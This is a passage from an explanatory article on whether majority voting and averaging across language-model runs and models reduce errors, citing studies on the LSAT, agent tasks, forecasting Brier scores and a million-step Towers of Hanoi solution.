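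Tieman and Markou then formed panels of five and let each answer only if at least three members agreed. The 200 most diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels with equally accurate members. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. Choosing diverse panels removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

### Repeated answers from larger models

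Larger models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 and other leading models each answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times. Replacing GPT-5's first answers with its majority answers corrected 18 errors and introduced none, raising its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When these models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

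Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. GPT-5 succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time in one run and 80.1 per cent with a majority vote of three runs. On the 55 per cent of tasks where all three runs agreed, it was right 88.1 per cent of the time. A user who can leave the other tasks to a person therefore gains much more than one who takes a vote. Even so, 61 per cent of the errors made by one of Anthropic's Claude models were the same in every run.

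Pooling does somewhat better when the answer is a probability. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.142, a 6.6 per cent improvement.

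In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. A supervising model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. Another, which searched the web for facts the forecasts disagreed on, scored 0.1125, so the improvement probably came from the new information. Moving the average forecasts further from 50 per cent, without any new information, lowered the score to 0.1076. The forecasts had been too close to 50 per cent, as the estimates of the guests who all expected 850 beans were too close to 850.

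Different models tend to make similar forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how much the models' misjudgments had in common, because the unpredictable part of an event's outcome adds the same error to every forecast of it. Even three forecasters who all knew the true probability would have perfectly correlated errors.

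*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found a correlation of 0.943 between seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches. Averaging the forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, while the individual models' scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. The best model did about as well as the bookmakers' odds, so there may have been little left to gain.

Combining models that differ can still help. When each question was limited to five forecasts, the best allocation in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) divided them among four models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, some weighted pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. But each group had about 70 possible pairs, so a user would have to know in advance which to pick, and adding more models did not consistently help.

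### A million steps without an error

Voting can help a great deal when errors are rare and fall in different places. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they queried fresh copies of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

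Suppose that one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the error rate they measured, and that errors are independent. Without voting, the full solution would contain about 1,050 errors. If p is the chance of a right answer, and all wrong answers are the same, the three-vote rule picks the right move with probability

p³/[p³ + (1 − p)³]

It then fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about one in a thousand. In practice, the system made no errors.

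Before starting, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors were independent by running the model twice on 10,000 of the moves, and no move went wrong in both runs. A few moves in the full solution were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes both failed.

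The prompt also gave the model the strategy to follow, so the model only had to apply it to the current position. Voting could succeed because the right move was the most likely answer at every step.
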